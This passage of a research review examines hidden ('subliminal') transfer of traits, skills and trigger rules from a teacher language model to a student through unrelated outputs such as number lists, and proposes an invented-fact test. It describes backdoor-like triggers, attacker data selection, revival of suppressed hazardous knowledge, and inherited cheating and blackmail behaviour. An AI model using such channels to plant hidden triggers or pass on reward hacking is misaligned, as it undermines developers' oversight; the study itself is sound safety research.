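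The EDL estimate depends on the optimizer and the learning rate, so these have to be the same in every comparison. A high EDL may partly reflect inefficient training. A low EDL is ambiguous because new information can also be small. A three-digit melting point takes about 10 bits, and the rule about answering in French when a prompt contains a female name also takes few, but neither was in the base model. Because EDL only measures how much a model had to learn, the history of its weights is needed to tell whether the information was there before.

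Large collections of facts are easier to classify. A thousand unrelated three-digit melting points contain about 10,000 bits. If a model has never learned the melting points, it must receive all of those bits, and EDL will count them only if the test covers the same compounds. If the model learned the melting points in pre-training and then stopped using them, a very small signal might bring most of them back at once. Deeb and Roger's experiment distinguishes these cases more simply than EDL does, by testing facts that the retraining left out.

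### Does the channel only amplify latent tendencies?

In their lecture notes, Syla and Li take the view that hidden transfer only amplifies tendencies the student already has, but their log-linear account assumes much of this conclusion. As a working hypothesis, they assume that fine-tuning shifts the model's default state but hardly affects how it represents requests and responses. Training can then change how much weight the model gives to features of a response that it already represents, but it cannot create new features. That is a reasonable description of learning to like owls, but it leaves little room for learning a new skill unless the existing features happen to separate right answers from wrong ones.

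Experiments on preferences cannot test that conclusion, because a disposition such as loving owls is always latent in a capable language model. Successful transfer of the preference would be expected under that conclusion, and a failure may only mean that the signal was too weak. The same is true of the other behaviours in the experiments that the notes describe, since a system prompt can produce all of them.

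The digit classifier is a better test, and the view fails it, because a student that starts from random weights has no latent ability to amplify. A defender of the view could reply that this was a small network trained on exact outputs, and that a language model trained on sampled text is different. To refute this narrower claim, a language model would have to learn something that no prompt could bring out before training and that the model it and the teacher both started from could not have contained. The October 2026 experiment with a random network was an attempt to meet these conditions. Letter counting doesn't meet them, because the base model already has some ability to count letters.

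The view also needs a limit on what counts as latent. With enough training, a model can learn almost anything, and calling all of that latent would make the view impossible to refute. Mao and colleagues avoid this problem by defining reachability, the best expected performance a model can attain with a stated kind of training and a fixed budget. Anyone who claims that an ability was latent in a student could likewise state how few bits of direct training should be enough to bring it out.

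### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

One developer might train a model on unfiltered data, including hazardous biology, and then suppress that knowledge with an unlearning method. Another might remove the hazardous material before training. Both models might get the same low score on a test of dangerous knowledge, but hidden transfer would only have to revive the knowledge in the first model, while it would have to teach it to the second.

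The first model may still contain the material, so a signal with no technical detail could make the model dangerous by making it more willing to use what it has stored. Even a channel that carries only dispositions is therefore a risk to this developer. The size of the risk is uncertain because Deeb and Roger retrained their models on facts of the same kind as the suppressed ones, and a topic filter could catch such data. Their result shows that suppressed facts can return without being taught again, but not that number lists would have the same effect.

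The second model lacks the facts, like the one that had never seen the invented birthdays. Making it more willing to answer does not supply them, so hidden transfer can teach it those facts only if the channel carries enough new information.

Real filters miss some documents, and a filtered model still learns a lot of ordinary biology. It may therefore need much less information to acquire a hazardous skill than a model that knows no biology. Similarly, the model that Donoway and colleagues had first taught a relevant skill needed less information to learn its target task. The protection is strongest for specific facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. A low test score can mean that knowledge is either missing or suppressed, so the developer needs records of the training data to know whether a model has this protection.

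## October 2026: tests with a new skill, a weak skill and a trigger rule

In October 2026, Dubiński and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2025 discovery, tried to transfer traits that a system prompt cannot easily produce. They tested a skill the base model lacked, a skill it had only weakly, and an arbitrary rule about when to switch languages.

### Predicting a random network

The new skill was to predict the outputs of the random network with 420 weights, which turns four numbers into four new ones using two layers of 16 units each. Dubiński and colleagues used whole numbers between −50 and 50 as inputs. They rescaled and rounded the outputs, which typically fell between −25 and 22. For example, the correct answer for the inputs −4, −16, −3 and 25 was 5, 6, −3, 3.

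To score a model on 3,000 new inputs, they used the coefficient of determination:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E}{V}$$

Here $E$ is the sum of the squared differences between the model's predictions and the correct outputs, and $V$ is the same sum for a model that always gives the average output. Perfect predictions score 1, and always giving the average scores 0. The researchers calculated $R^2$ for each of the four outputs and took the mean. For comparison, they used 50,000 examples to fit a linear formula that predicts each output as a weighted sum of the four inputs plus a constant. This formula scored 0.27, so a model that does clearly better must have learned something about the network that no linear formula can express.

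The teacher was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a downloadable model from Alibaba, fine-tuned on the same 50,000 examples. It scored 0.56 after one pass through them and 0.92 after five. The teacher then extended 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 requests from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. A filter removed every example that contained any digit, or any word from the number task's prompt.

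Dubiński and colleagues trained the student, a fresh copy of the base model, to match the teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. These probabilities could have leaked numbers that never appeared in the text, much as the word "bear" leaked in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also deleted the probabilities for digits, number words and words such as "minus", and rescaled the rest.

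The student scored 0.38. Its predictions were off by 3.7 on average, compared with 1.05 for the teacher and 5.5 for always giving the average output. All 3,000 of its answers consisted of four numbers, a format the base model had produced only three times. By the common-ancestor test, the student had received new information through word lists and answers to general questions.

### How far this result goes

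The student learned to predict the network only when it had the teacher's probabilities. Another student, trained on the same text but with only the tokens the teacher had written, scored 0.00. Its average error was 5.9, slightly worse than always giving the average. All of its answers had the right format, so it had picked up the habit of answering with four numbers from text alone, but it had learned nothing useful about which numbers to give.

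The effect also varied between networks. Dubiński and colleagues tried three and reported the one with the strongest transfer as their main result.

| Random network | Linear formula | Student trained on probabilities | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Second | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Third (main result) | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

Two of the three students did worse than the linear formula, which came from 50,000 correct examples, while the students saw none. They had still learned something, because a score well above zero requires information about the particular network. Both also beat the formula on one of the four outputs, which a linear formula predicts badly.

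But a score of this size doesn't require much information. The linear formula has only 20 numbers. At about five bits each, they total 100 bits, roughly the content of two of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. The main student needed more, though perhaps not much more.

A student can also learn a random network of this kind approximately. The network is a smooth function, so similar inputs give similar outputs, and every answer depends on the same 420 weights. A student with a rough approximation of the network therefore gets a little closer on every question. The melting points of unrelated compounds have no such structure. Predictions that are roughly right also earn partial credit under $R^2$, whereas a password with a few wrong characters is useless.

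The student trained on sampled tokens may have failed partly because it had too little data. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a student needed far more data to recover a steering vector from sampled tokens than from probabilities. In this test, both students had the same 260,000 examples, so the score of 0.00 does not show that text could never carry this skill.

### Counting letters

The base model could already count letters, but badly. When Dubiński and colleagues asked it how often a letter occurred in 11 to 13 words, it was right 27.3% of the time. They fine-tuned a teacher on 39,600 solved examples, which raised its accuracy to 97.6%, and collected its answers to 11,000 Alpaca requests. They left out any request or answer with words related to spelling or counting letters. This time the student trained only on the text.

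The student's accuracy rose to 44.1%, averaged over three training runs. A control student, trained on the base model's answers to the same requests, stayed at 26.6%. When the researchers restricted LoRA to the attention layers in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%, although its teacher was slightly less accurate than before (95.2%). They note that this restriction is not standard practice, so 44.1% is probably closer to what a developer would see.

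Models tend to undercount letters, so part of the gain could come from a general shift toward larger numbers. In one system prompt, the researchers told the base model that the true count is usually larger than it seems. Neither this nor any other prompt they tried raised its score above 29.8%, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Either way, the experiment did not measure how much the student still had to learn. It is good evidence that ordinary text can strengthen an existing skill, but it provides little evidence on whether text can carry new facts.

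### One word at a time

A month earlier, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, had improved existing skills with even less from the teacher. They looked for requests that were unrelated to the teacher's special skill and for which the base model gave almost equal probability to two ordinary words, such as "jacket" and "tie". A small change in the weights can change which word the model picks, so the teacher's answer reveals a little about its fine-tuning.

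In the main experiment, the teacher was a copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B with extra training in programming, and the student trained on 5,664 of the teacher's one-word answers. The student solved 51.2% of the problems in a programming test, as many as the teacher. The base model solved 43.3%, and control students trained on the same words paired with the wrong requests solved 45.9%. Of the 19 problems that the teacher could solve and the base model could not, the students solved 64% on average and the controls 21%. On six multiple-choice tests, the gains over similar controls were only 0.8 to 2.9 percentage points, and part of each gain arose because the controls scored slightly below the base model.

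Zhang and colleagues then tried two teachers with much larger advantages. One had learned a substitution cipher and gained about 97 points of accuracy on it, but its students did not improve at all. The key to such a cipher contains only about 88 bits for a 26-letter alphabet. A few thousand choices between two words can carry far more than that, so limited capacity probably doesn't explain the failure. The other teacher had memorized the solutions to the programming test, and its student did worse than the base model. This second result is less informative because that teacher came from Qwen3-1.7B, a model in which even ordinary programming skill had not clearly transferred.

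The cipher and random-network tests had one result in common. When students had only the words a teacher chose, existing skills improved but new ones did not appear.

### Prompts and steering vectors

No system prompt that Dubiński and colleagues tried came close to reproducing what the students had learned about the random network. With a prompt that stated the task and the answer format, the base model's average error was 28.6. Describing the network's architecture lowered it to 12.3. With 128 solved examples in the prompt, the error fell to 5.6, still slightly worse than always answering with the average. None of these prompts listed the network's 420 weights. A prompt that did would contain all the necessary information, but the model would have to do nearly 400 multiplications without writing anything down.

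Training a steering vector is a stronger test, because Blank and colleagues had explained hidden transfer as the student copying such a vector from the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues used a method from Wang and colleagues to train a vector of 2,048 numbers directly on solved examples. They added it at one layer and only at the last token of each request. On ordinary test inputs, the best vector did about as well as the student.

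The researchers then added 0.5 to every input number, which put the inputs between the whole numbers used in training, and recalculated the correct answers. Separately, they wrote the original numbers as English words.

| Inputs | Linear formula | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Whole numbers plus 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
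| Whole numbers in words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The student's performance held up much better than the vector's after the changes. When the inputs shifted by 0.5, the student and teacher both kept about three quarters of their original scores, while the vector kept just over a quarter. This suggests that the student had acquired a weaker version of the teacher's skill, and that the vector worked mainly for the kind of input it had been fitted on. However, the student's score fell below the linear formula's when the inputs were given in words.

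The results for letter counting were similar. The best vector scored 48.8%, more than the first student but less than the attention-only one. On counts from 11 to 15, which were above those in the teacher's training examples, the vector got none right. The attention-only student got 11.1% right, compared with 0.1% for the base model. The student's score is low enough that a tendency towards larger answers could explain part of it.

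These results weaken the steering-vector account less than they may seem to. The student's score of 0.38 is not by itself evidence against the account, because the vector scored 0.39. The vector's score is surprising, since the account seemed to imply that a constant shift could not teach part of a new skill. It shows that one fixed vector, together with the rest of the model, can hold new information about an arbitrary function, at least when the function is smooth.

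The evidence comes from the tests with changed inputs, which did not compare the vector and the student on equal terms. The researchers fitted the vector to solved examples in a single format, whereas the student learned from a teacher that could partly handle the other formats too. They also added the vector at only one token, while Blank and colleagues added the student's vector at every token when they tested whether it could produce a preference. A more direct test would measure the shift in the student's own activations and remove it, as Blank and colleagues did for animal preferences. If the student could still predict the network, something other than a constant shift would have to explain that ability. Dubiński and colleagues themselves conclude that steering vectors may explain some hidden transfer but probably not all of it.

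The chess experiment fits the steering account better because it tested for a disposition to cheat. Students trained on a cheating teacher's probabilities for number lists tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the base model.

### French after female names

For the trigger rule, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3.5-9B as teachers, training them to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. On average, the teachers used French for 95.5% of prompts with female names and for none of the others. Each teacher continued 200,000 lists of numbers. The researchers removed the continuations that the base model would also have written, then kept the half of the rest that had the highest probability under the teacher relative to the base model. This left about 90,000. An attacker could select data this way, but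 a dataset shared in good faith would not have been, so the results may overstate how easily a rule would spread by accident.

After training on the teachers' probabilities for these lists, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of prompts with male names or no name. For female names that the teachers had not trained on, the rate was 20.2%, so the students had connected French with female names in general. The rate was 17.3% when the prompt had unfamiliar wording.

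The three students' rates were 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%. Each student had its own teacher and its own lists, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the random seed behind the data matters much more for transferred preferences than the seed for training. The choice of layers had an even larger effect here. These students used a rank-8 LoRA on the attention layers. With a LoRA of the same rank on every layer in both teacher and student, French never appeared in more than 1% of answers.

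The students had learned more than their answers showed. Dubiński and colleagues took the difference between the log-probabilities of a French and an English answer to the same prompt, and measured how much it grew when the name was female instead of male. This gap was 12.0 for the students, more than a quarter of the teachers' 42.1. Some students in other set-ups had a gap but never wrote French. A similar measurement could detect the transfer of an invented fact even if the transfer were too weak to change the student's answer.

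The rule also passed through sampled tokens, though in a single run and with far more data. The student trained on 4.5 million lists and first wrote French after about 3.4 million. Its rate of French responses to prompts with female names reached 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end, still with no French on the other prompts. The dataset was 50 times as large as the one with probabilities, but this ratio is not a precise measure of how much more data a student needs without them, because other parts of the setup also changed. The researchers changed the student's LoRA and selected the lists differently, and this teacher had learned the rule through a steering vector instead of a LoRA.

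The trigger rule is compatible with the steering-vector account. The researchers added the same vector to every prompt, yet the teacher passed on French only for female names. Wang and colleagues had also used a constant vector to produce a trigger for risky choices, which worked in a similar way. That trigger stopped working when they restored the original model's queries, the part of the attention mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the last token draws on.

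Like many facts, the connection between female names and French is arbitrary, so the student must have got it from the teacher. But it contains very little information, since choosing one trigger from 1,000 and one language from 100 takes less than 17 bits.

### Other triggers, and questions from a science test

An earlier, less formal experiment had a different outcome. *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning* describes a test by Sudarsh Kunnavakkam and a co-author in which the teacher model talked about owls whenever a prompt began with "mango". Students trained on the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts named owls more often than control students did, but "mango" had no special effect on them. The teacher had sometimes mentioned owls without the trigger, which may have made a general preference for owls easier to pick up.

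Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, taught models from two families to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Students trained on sampled text refused 1.7% of such requests and students trained on probabilities refused 20.5%, compared with 2.2% for the base models. The highest rate was 85.5%, but that is not a clear case of hidden transfer, because the trigger consisted of common words, such as "name" and "many", that the researchers had picked for their frequency in the training text. When the training data consisted of number lists, students trained on probabilities refused 9.9% on average.

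Mansurov and colleagues argue that a broad property changes a teacher's outputs in many places, while a trigger rule changes them very little when the trigger is absent. This would explain why sampled text did not pass on the refusals. The French rule shows that even these small changes can pass on a trigger rule, given more data. Mansurov and colleagues trained each student on only 3,000 examples, while the French student needed over three million before it showed any effect from sampled text.

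They also fine-tuned teachers on science questions and had them write number lists. In one case, they trained the teacher on school-level questions and tested the student on different ones. A student trained on the lists scored 56.3%, compared with 47.4% for a control student whose teacher had no such training. The student may have improved at a skill, but the test did not require any particular answer its teacher had learned. The student was also a smaller model that did not start from the teacher's weights, so its gain may have a different cause from the owl effect.

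Their other test came closer to testing whether facts transfer. It used GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and the teacher's training material included the test questions. The same small model's score rose from 26.3% to 29.8% after training on this teacher's number lists, but it also rose to 28.3% with lists from the untrained teacher. The difference is three questions out of 198 in a single training run, which is too few to show that any of the teacher's answers reached the student.

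## Testing the channel with invented facts

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle whether hidden transfer carries facts. Researchers would have to train a teacher model on an arbitrary invented fact, like the Arc Constant proposed in 2025, and check whether a student model learns it from the teacher's unrelated outputs. A few experiments have come close, and their weaknesses help show what a decisive test would need.

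### Memorized exam answers

The closest experiment to a test with invented facts is the GPQA test by Mansurov and colleagues. Number lists from a trained teacher raised a small student's score by only three questions more than lists from an untrained teacher did. The trained teacher had trained on 448 questions, including all 198 in the test, but answered only 56.6% of those 198 correctly, so it had fewer memorized answers to pass on than its training would suggest.

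The effect looked larger when the teacher answered 3,000 general questions in ordinary language. The same student then scored 31.3%, compared with 26.3% after training on the untrained teacher's answers, a difference of ten questions. When the student trained on the teachers' probabilities, the difference was eight questions. But chance typically moves a score on 198 questions by about six questions in either direction, and each figure comes from a single training run. The results for students with the same base as their teacher are also puzzling. Probabilities should carry more than sampled text, yet Gemma-4B got four more questions right after training on sampled number lists and one fewer after training on probabilities for those lists.

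Even a reliable gain would be ambiguous. Training on exam questions can make a teacher better at science or at multiple-choice tests in general, as well as teaching it particular answers. A comparison with an untrained teacher cannot show which of these the student received, because the untrained teacher has gained none of them. Behrens and Zdeborová separated particular answers from general skill in a very small model. Their teacher memorized 3,830 sums in which the answer is the remainder after division by 113. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of these sums did better on the other memorized sums than on sums the teacher had never seen, so they had received some of its particular answers.

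Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, had earlier found a much stronger effect with exam answers. Their teacher, a two-layer version of BERT, learned the GPQA answers and scored 95.5%. They trained a student of the same design to match the teacher's scores for the answer options in 20,000 medical exam questions. The student got 73.9% of the GPQA questions right, whereas ordinary training on medical questions gave 25.8%, about chance. When the researchers replaced every medical question and option with random characters, the student still scored 49.0%. If a student's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, 73.9% corresponds to about 150 bits of information about the 198 answers, and 49.0% to about 38 bits.

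This is good evidence that a teacher's exact scores on nonsense can carry information about memorized answers. But the student only had to pick the right option out of four, and it trained on the same kind of output the test used. The effect was also weaker in a larger text model, Llama 3.2 3B, where the student reached 39.4% although its teacher had memorized every answer. No control teacher had learned different answers, so part of the gain could come from something correct GPQA options have in common, such as their wording.

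### Implanting a fact

Invented facts avoid some of these problems, provided the teacher really learns them. The usual way to teach them is synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers describe a world in which an invented fact is true and have a language model write thousands of documents set in it, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. They then train the teacher to predict the text, as in pre-training.

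Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with two others, using 24 false facts and the chat model Llama 3.3 70B. One alternative was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that another model had written. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly. The facts ranged from the plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour, to the absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each method, the researchers examined three things:

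- whether the model used the fact in indirectly related tasks, for example by letting a false baking temperature affect its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget
- whether it kept to the fact when told to doubt it, or when another model argued against it
- whether its internal activations for the fact resembled those for true statements

Prompted models used the facts in related tasks but often abandoned them under pressure, and the models' activations for these facts differed from those for genuine knowledge. Directly edited models did poorly on all three tests. Models trained on documents usually passed all three, except on facts that contradicted basic knowledge. For example, one used the invented inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text.

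For a test of hidden transfer, this favours using documents to implant the facts, and choosing facts that contradict nothing the model knows. In early versions, the trained models tended to mention the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions, and a teacher that does this could pass the fact on openly. Slocum and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and by starting every document with a tag that the model saw but was not trained to predict. But a procedure that stops the fact from affecting unrelated answers might also remove the faint traces that hidden transfer depends on.

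### The same preference in different documents

Tang and colleagues found that the way documents present a trait can affect how well it transfers. They trained Pythia-160M teachers on documents that presented the bear as people's favorite animal. Students then learned from these teachers' probabilities for ordinary text. For comparison, other students learned from a placebo teacher trained on synthetic documents that did not mention animals.

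When the researchers moved the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher's preference stayed about as strong, but much less of it transferred. This held for every number of documents they tried, down to about 500. Writing the statements in the first person instead of the third made the teacher's preference stronger and the transfer weaker. Transfer fell steadily as they removed the statements from more of the documents.

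In Tang and colleagues' experiments with number lists, teachers with a stronger preference generally passed on more of it, but the strength of the preference did not fully predict how much a student received. The same may well be true of facts. If so, a teacher that recites its fact perfectly could still fail to pass it on because of how its documents were worded, so a negative result with one set of documents would not be conclusive.

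One result suggests that more than preferences can pass from documents to a student. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model about its own hidden habits. They report that students trained on the model's unrelated chat answers picked up this knowledge if they shared its base model, while a student with a different base picked up far less of it.

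### A test that would decide the matter

Suppose researchers invent 100 minerals and give each one a code word, drawn at random from a list of 1,024 words. Each code word carries exactly 10 bits of information, and no model can have encountered the pairings before. The researchers write documents stating, for example, that the surveyors' code word for velmorite is "lantern". They train a copy of the base model, the first teacher, on these documents until it reliably recalls the code words. They train a second teacher on the same documents with the code words shuffled among the minerals. The two teachers have seen the same names and words, and differ only in which word belongs to which mineral.

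Both teachers continue number lists in one version of the experiment and answer general requests in another. Code words suit this test better than numerical facts because a number list might contain a secret number. With general requests, the filter should remove any answer that contains a mineral's name or any of the 1,024 words. If the researchers also test numerical facts, it should remove digits too.

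The filter must treat both teachers alike. If it removed only the code words that a particular teacher had learned, their absence could reveal them, just as Long and Paulo created a preference for elephants by choosing which random numbers to leave out of training.

Some students train on the sampled text and others on the teacher's probabilities. For the second group, the researchers also have to delete the probabilities of every name and code word. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, words related to the preferred animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the base model's.

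Other teachers learn a single fact instead of a hundred. A steering vector might carry one code word but could hardly encode a hundred different pairings. Code phrases of 4 or 16 words (40 or 160 bits) would show how much of a single fact transfers.

Three additions would make the results easier to interpret. The first is a preference for owls in both teachers. If even that fails to transfer, the channel is not working and the failure of the facts is uninformative. The second is a set of older facts, which the researchers teach to the base model and then suppress with an unlearning method before making any teacher or student from it. The teachers then relearn these facts along with the new ones. The third is a student with a different base model, which can help detect leaks. A code word that got past the filter in readable form should help any competent student, whereas the letter-counting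 skill in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment did not transfer to such a student.

### Detecting a fact before the student can recall it

A student may receive part of a fact without stating it. Mansurov and colleagues trained their refusing teachers to answer with one fixed sentence, and no student reproduced it word for word. But in students made from Qwen3-1.7B, the sentence's average log-probability per token rose from −4.95 before training to −2.81 after training on sampled number lists, and to −2.10 after training on the teacher's probabilities. The researchers compared these figures only with the base model's, so training on any number lists might have produced part of the rise.

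Matched distractors, meaning wrong answers of the same kind, help to solve this problem. For each mineral, the researchers ask for the code word and calculate

$$g = \log_2 1024 + \log_2 \frac{p(a)}{\sum_c p(c)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the student's probability for the right word, and the sum runs over all 1,024 code words. The value of $g$ is 0 if the student gives every code word the same probability, and 10 if it gives all its probability to the right one. Raising the probability of every code word by the same factor doesn't change $g$.

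A student with no information about the draw cannot average above zero in the long run, whichever words it favours. Favouring some words means giving others less than an equal share of probability, and because the score is logarithmic, the losses on those words outweigh the gains on the favoured ones. Apart from sampling error, a positive average is therefore a lower bound on the number of bits per fact that reached the student.

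The table shows made-up results for 100 minerals, as averages of $g$ in bits.

| Student trained on outputs from | Scored on the first teacher's pairings | Scored on the second teacher's pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| First teacher | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Second teacher | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The first teacher's student averages 0.5 on its own teacher's pairings, which means it typically gives the right word a probability of about 0.14% among the 1,024 words, compared with 0.10% for blind guessing. If asked for all 100 code words, it would probably get none right and so fail a test of exact recall. Yet it has received at least 0.5 bits per fact, or 50 bits in total.

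Only part of that concerns the pairings. The student also does better than the control on the shuffled pairings (−0.1 against −0.6), so it favours the words that appeared in its teacher's documents, whatever the mineral. Similarly, the students of cat-hating teachers in Amjith and colleagues' experiments mostly picked up the topic. The remaining 0.6 bits (0.5 minus −0.1) depend on which word belongs to which mineral. The second teacher's student shows the same difference.

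If $g$ varies by about 2 bits from one mineral to the next, the standard error of this 0.6-bit effect is about 0.2 bits, so the result would be fairly convincing. With only one mineral, the researchers could not distinguish the same effect from that variation, and they would need many single-fact teachers, each with its own code word, to detect it.

With more than two teachers, they can use a method from the LessWrong post *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, which scores every student on every teacher's trait and fits the model

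$$y_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + \gamma\,\delta_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score of teacher $i$'s student on teacher $j$'s facts, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $r_i$ allows for a student that does well on everything, $c_j$ allows for a set of facts that is easy for everyone, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Since $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ measures the extra score students get on their own teacher's facts, which is 0.6 in the table. The post reports a $\gamma$ of 0.149, with a standard error of 0.045, for three small students whose teachers favoured business, politics or entertainment.

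### Reading the results

For skills, the letter-counting experiment has already ruled out the answer that the channel carries only dispositions. For facts, all three answers are still possible, and each predicts a different result:

- If the channel carries only dispositions, the students will pick up the preference for owls, but they will do no better than the control on either the older facts or the new ones.
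- If it also revives latent knowledge, the suppressed facts will come back, while $\gamma$ for the new facts will stay near zero.
- If it carries new information, $\gamma$ for the new facts will be clearly positive, and it should stay positive when the researchers repeat the test with freshly drawn code words.

The third result could take several forms. If a lone code word transfers well but a hundred pairings give only a fraction of a bit each, the channel can carry a single fact but probably not a large body of knowledge. If the total number of bits grows in proportion to the number of facts, transfer of large bodies of knowledge becomes a more realistic concern. If $\gamma$ is positive only for students trained on probabilities, the finding matters mainly to developers who have access to the teacher.

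Comparing the two sets of pairings guards against several false positives, because a student that has only become more familiar with the minerals, more willing to name code words or better at answering short questions should improve equally on both sets. Leaks are harder to exclude, because a code word that slips through the filter favours the right pairing. If a student with a different base gained just as much, that would suggest a leak but not prove one, since Tang and colleagues found that some preferences also transfer between different bases. The researchers should therefore also search the transfer data for other forms of the code words, such as translations, misspellings and numerical codes for letters. They also need to choose the training length and learning rate using one half of the minerals and report results for the other half. Otherwise, picking the best of many students would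 supply a few bits of information about the answers.

A negative result would be convincing only if the experiment used a lot of data, especially with sampled text. The French rule appeared in a student's answers only after the student had trained on millions of sampled number lists, so an experiment that stopped at the usual 10,000 would have missed it.

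## How much of the base model must be shared

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer only between models with a shared base. An apparent exception was the pair GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they thought probably came from the same checkpoint. Others have since repeated the finding in a stronger form. In November 2026 Amjith and colleagues still described a shared base as a requirement, although several groups had found exceptions.

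The gradient theorem covers only students that start from the teacher's base, so it does not show that transfer requires a shared base. Sharing a base model means sharing the random weights before pre-training, the training text and its order, the architecture, and the token vocabulary. A GPT model and a Qwen model probably differ in all of these, so a failed transfer between them does not show which difference matters.

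### Ordinary text that works on any model

The first consistent exceptions came from text with more meaning than number lists. For the LessWrong post *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, researchers had Google's Gemma 3 12B answer general requests briefly while expressing a love of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They used about a hundred search patterns for each subject to remove answers that referred to it. A second model, told what to look for, then rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any answer it flagged even once. Students from the Qwen and OLMo families still came to name the subject as their favourite about as readily as Gemma 3 12B itself did, while students trained on clean data did not.

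Some of the answers contained hints that any model could use. When asked for a metaphor for winter, the teacher that favored the United Kingdom answered "a grey, tweed cloak". Every model's training text associates tweed with Britain, whereas a link between owls and the number 087 may exist only in one model. The students' mistakes also suggest they were picking up vague hints. After the stricter filtering, many students of the Catholic teacher preferred Eastern Orthodoxy, and many students of the Stalinist teacher preferred Lenin. A commenter removed the most obvious examples and showed Claude Opus 4.5 a thousand answers from each dataset. The model identified the United Kingdom and New York, guessed Russia for Stalin, and failed on the other two.

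Feng and colleagues examined the Catholicism data from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026), which uses much the same method. About one answer in two hundred contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". When they repeated the filtering with a different model, it rejected about half of a sample of these answers, compared with 2% of the others. When this model filtered new data, students trained on that data named Catholicism about half as often. So at least part of the effect came from meaning that the first filter had missed, and that part is not hidden transfer in the sense used here.

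### Habits inherited between Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026, describes a similar problem in Google's own models. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means training a model on example answers. The researchers took Gemini 3 Flash before this stage and trained several versions of it on answers to 10,000 requests from OLMo's fine-tuning data. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers for one version, and models from other companies wrote them for the other versions.

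The student of Gemini 3.1 Pro picked up its teacher's habits of doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. These habits did not persist when the student trained on the answers in OLMo's original data, and training on answers from two other models gave a similar result. A third habit, expressing distress when a user keeps calling its answers wrong, depended little on which model had written the training answers.

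Removing the most relevant examples hardly helped. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, one of the answers mentioned a date. The student no longer doubted the date when the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to those requests with the ones from OLMo's data, but the doubt remained when they deleted the requests instead. The same thing happened with blackmail when they replaced or deleted 540 requests that involved role-play. Gemini's other answers were apparently enough to pass on both habits unless other examples counteracted them.

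Google DeepMind counts the result as evidence against hidden transfer because the two Gemini models started from different weights. That argument is weaker now that preferences have passed between models with different starting weights, even through numbers. Readable hints are still the simpler explanation, since the students trained on thousands of ordinary answers. The student may also have needed little from its teacher, because if most of its pre-training text dates from before 2026, pre-training may already have made it likely to question the date. Arthur Conmy's *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (2026) describes a way to reproduce such cases with downloadable models, so outsiders can study them without access to Gemini.

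### Number lists between model families

Number lists contain far fewer readable hints. Feng and colleagues had a Qwen2.5-7B model that favored cats write a million lists, then trained two students on them. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The student based on Llama-3.1-8B did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one training run, but runs on 200,000 of the lists showed the same gap.

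Some of the signal in the numbers therefore transfers across model families, but most of it depends on the base model. Such a gap would follow from the steering-vector account, because the same trait affects the numbers differently in different models. Blank and colleagues found that a trait's vector from one variant of OLMo-3-7B helped predict the other variant's number lists, but vectors from unrelated families did not.

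### Separating the parts of a shared base

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues separately tested parts of a shared base, such as the starting weights and the training text. They used small open models whose developers had trained many versions under controlled conditions. Some versions of Pythia-160M start from the same random weights but see the training text in a different order. Others were supposed to differ only in their starting weights, but Tang and colleagues found that the released versions all had the same starting weights, so they trained two new models. For OLMo-1B, they compared versions with different starting weights, different training texts or both.

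They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer one animal and trained students on 10,000 of its number lists, as in their test of number frequencies, but here the student could start from a different model than the teacher. They averaged the probability that the student gave the animal across 50 sentence openings, such as "My favorite animal species is the", and compared this average with the one for control students.

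Many of the effects were small, and the researchers tried many training settings, so a few high scores could easily have occurred by chance. They therefore counted exceedances. A student is an exceedance if its probability for the animal is higher than that of every control student:

$$p_{\text{student}} > \max_c\, p_{\text{control},\,c}$$

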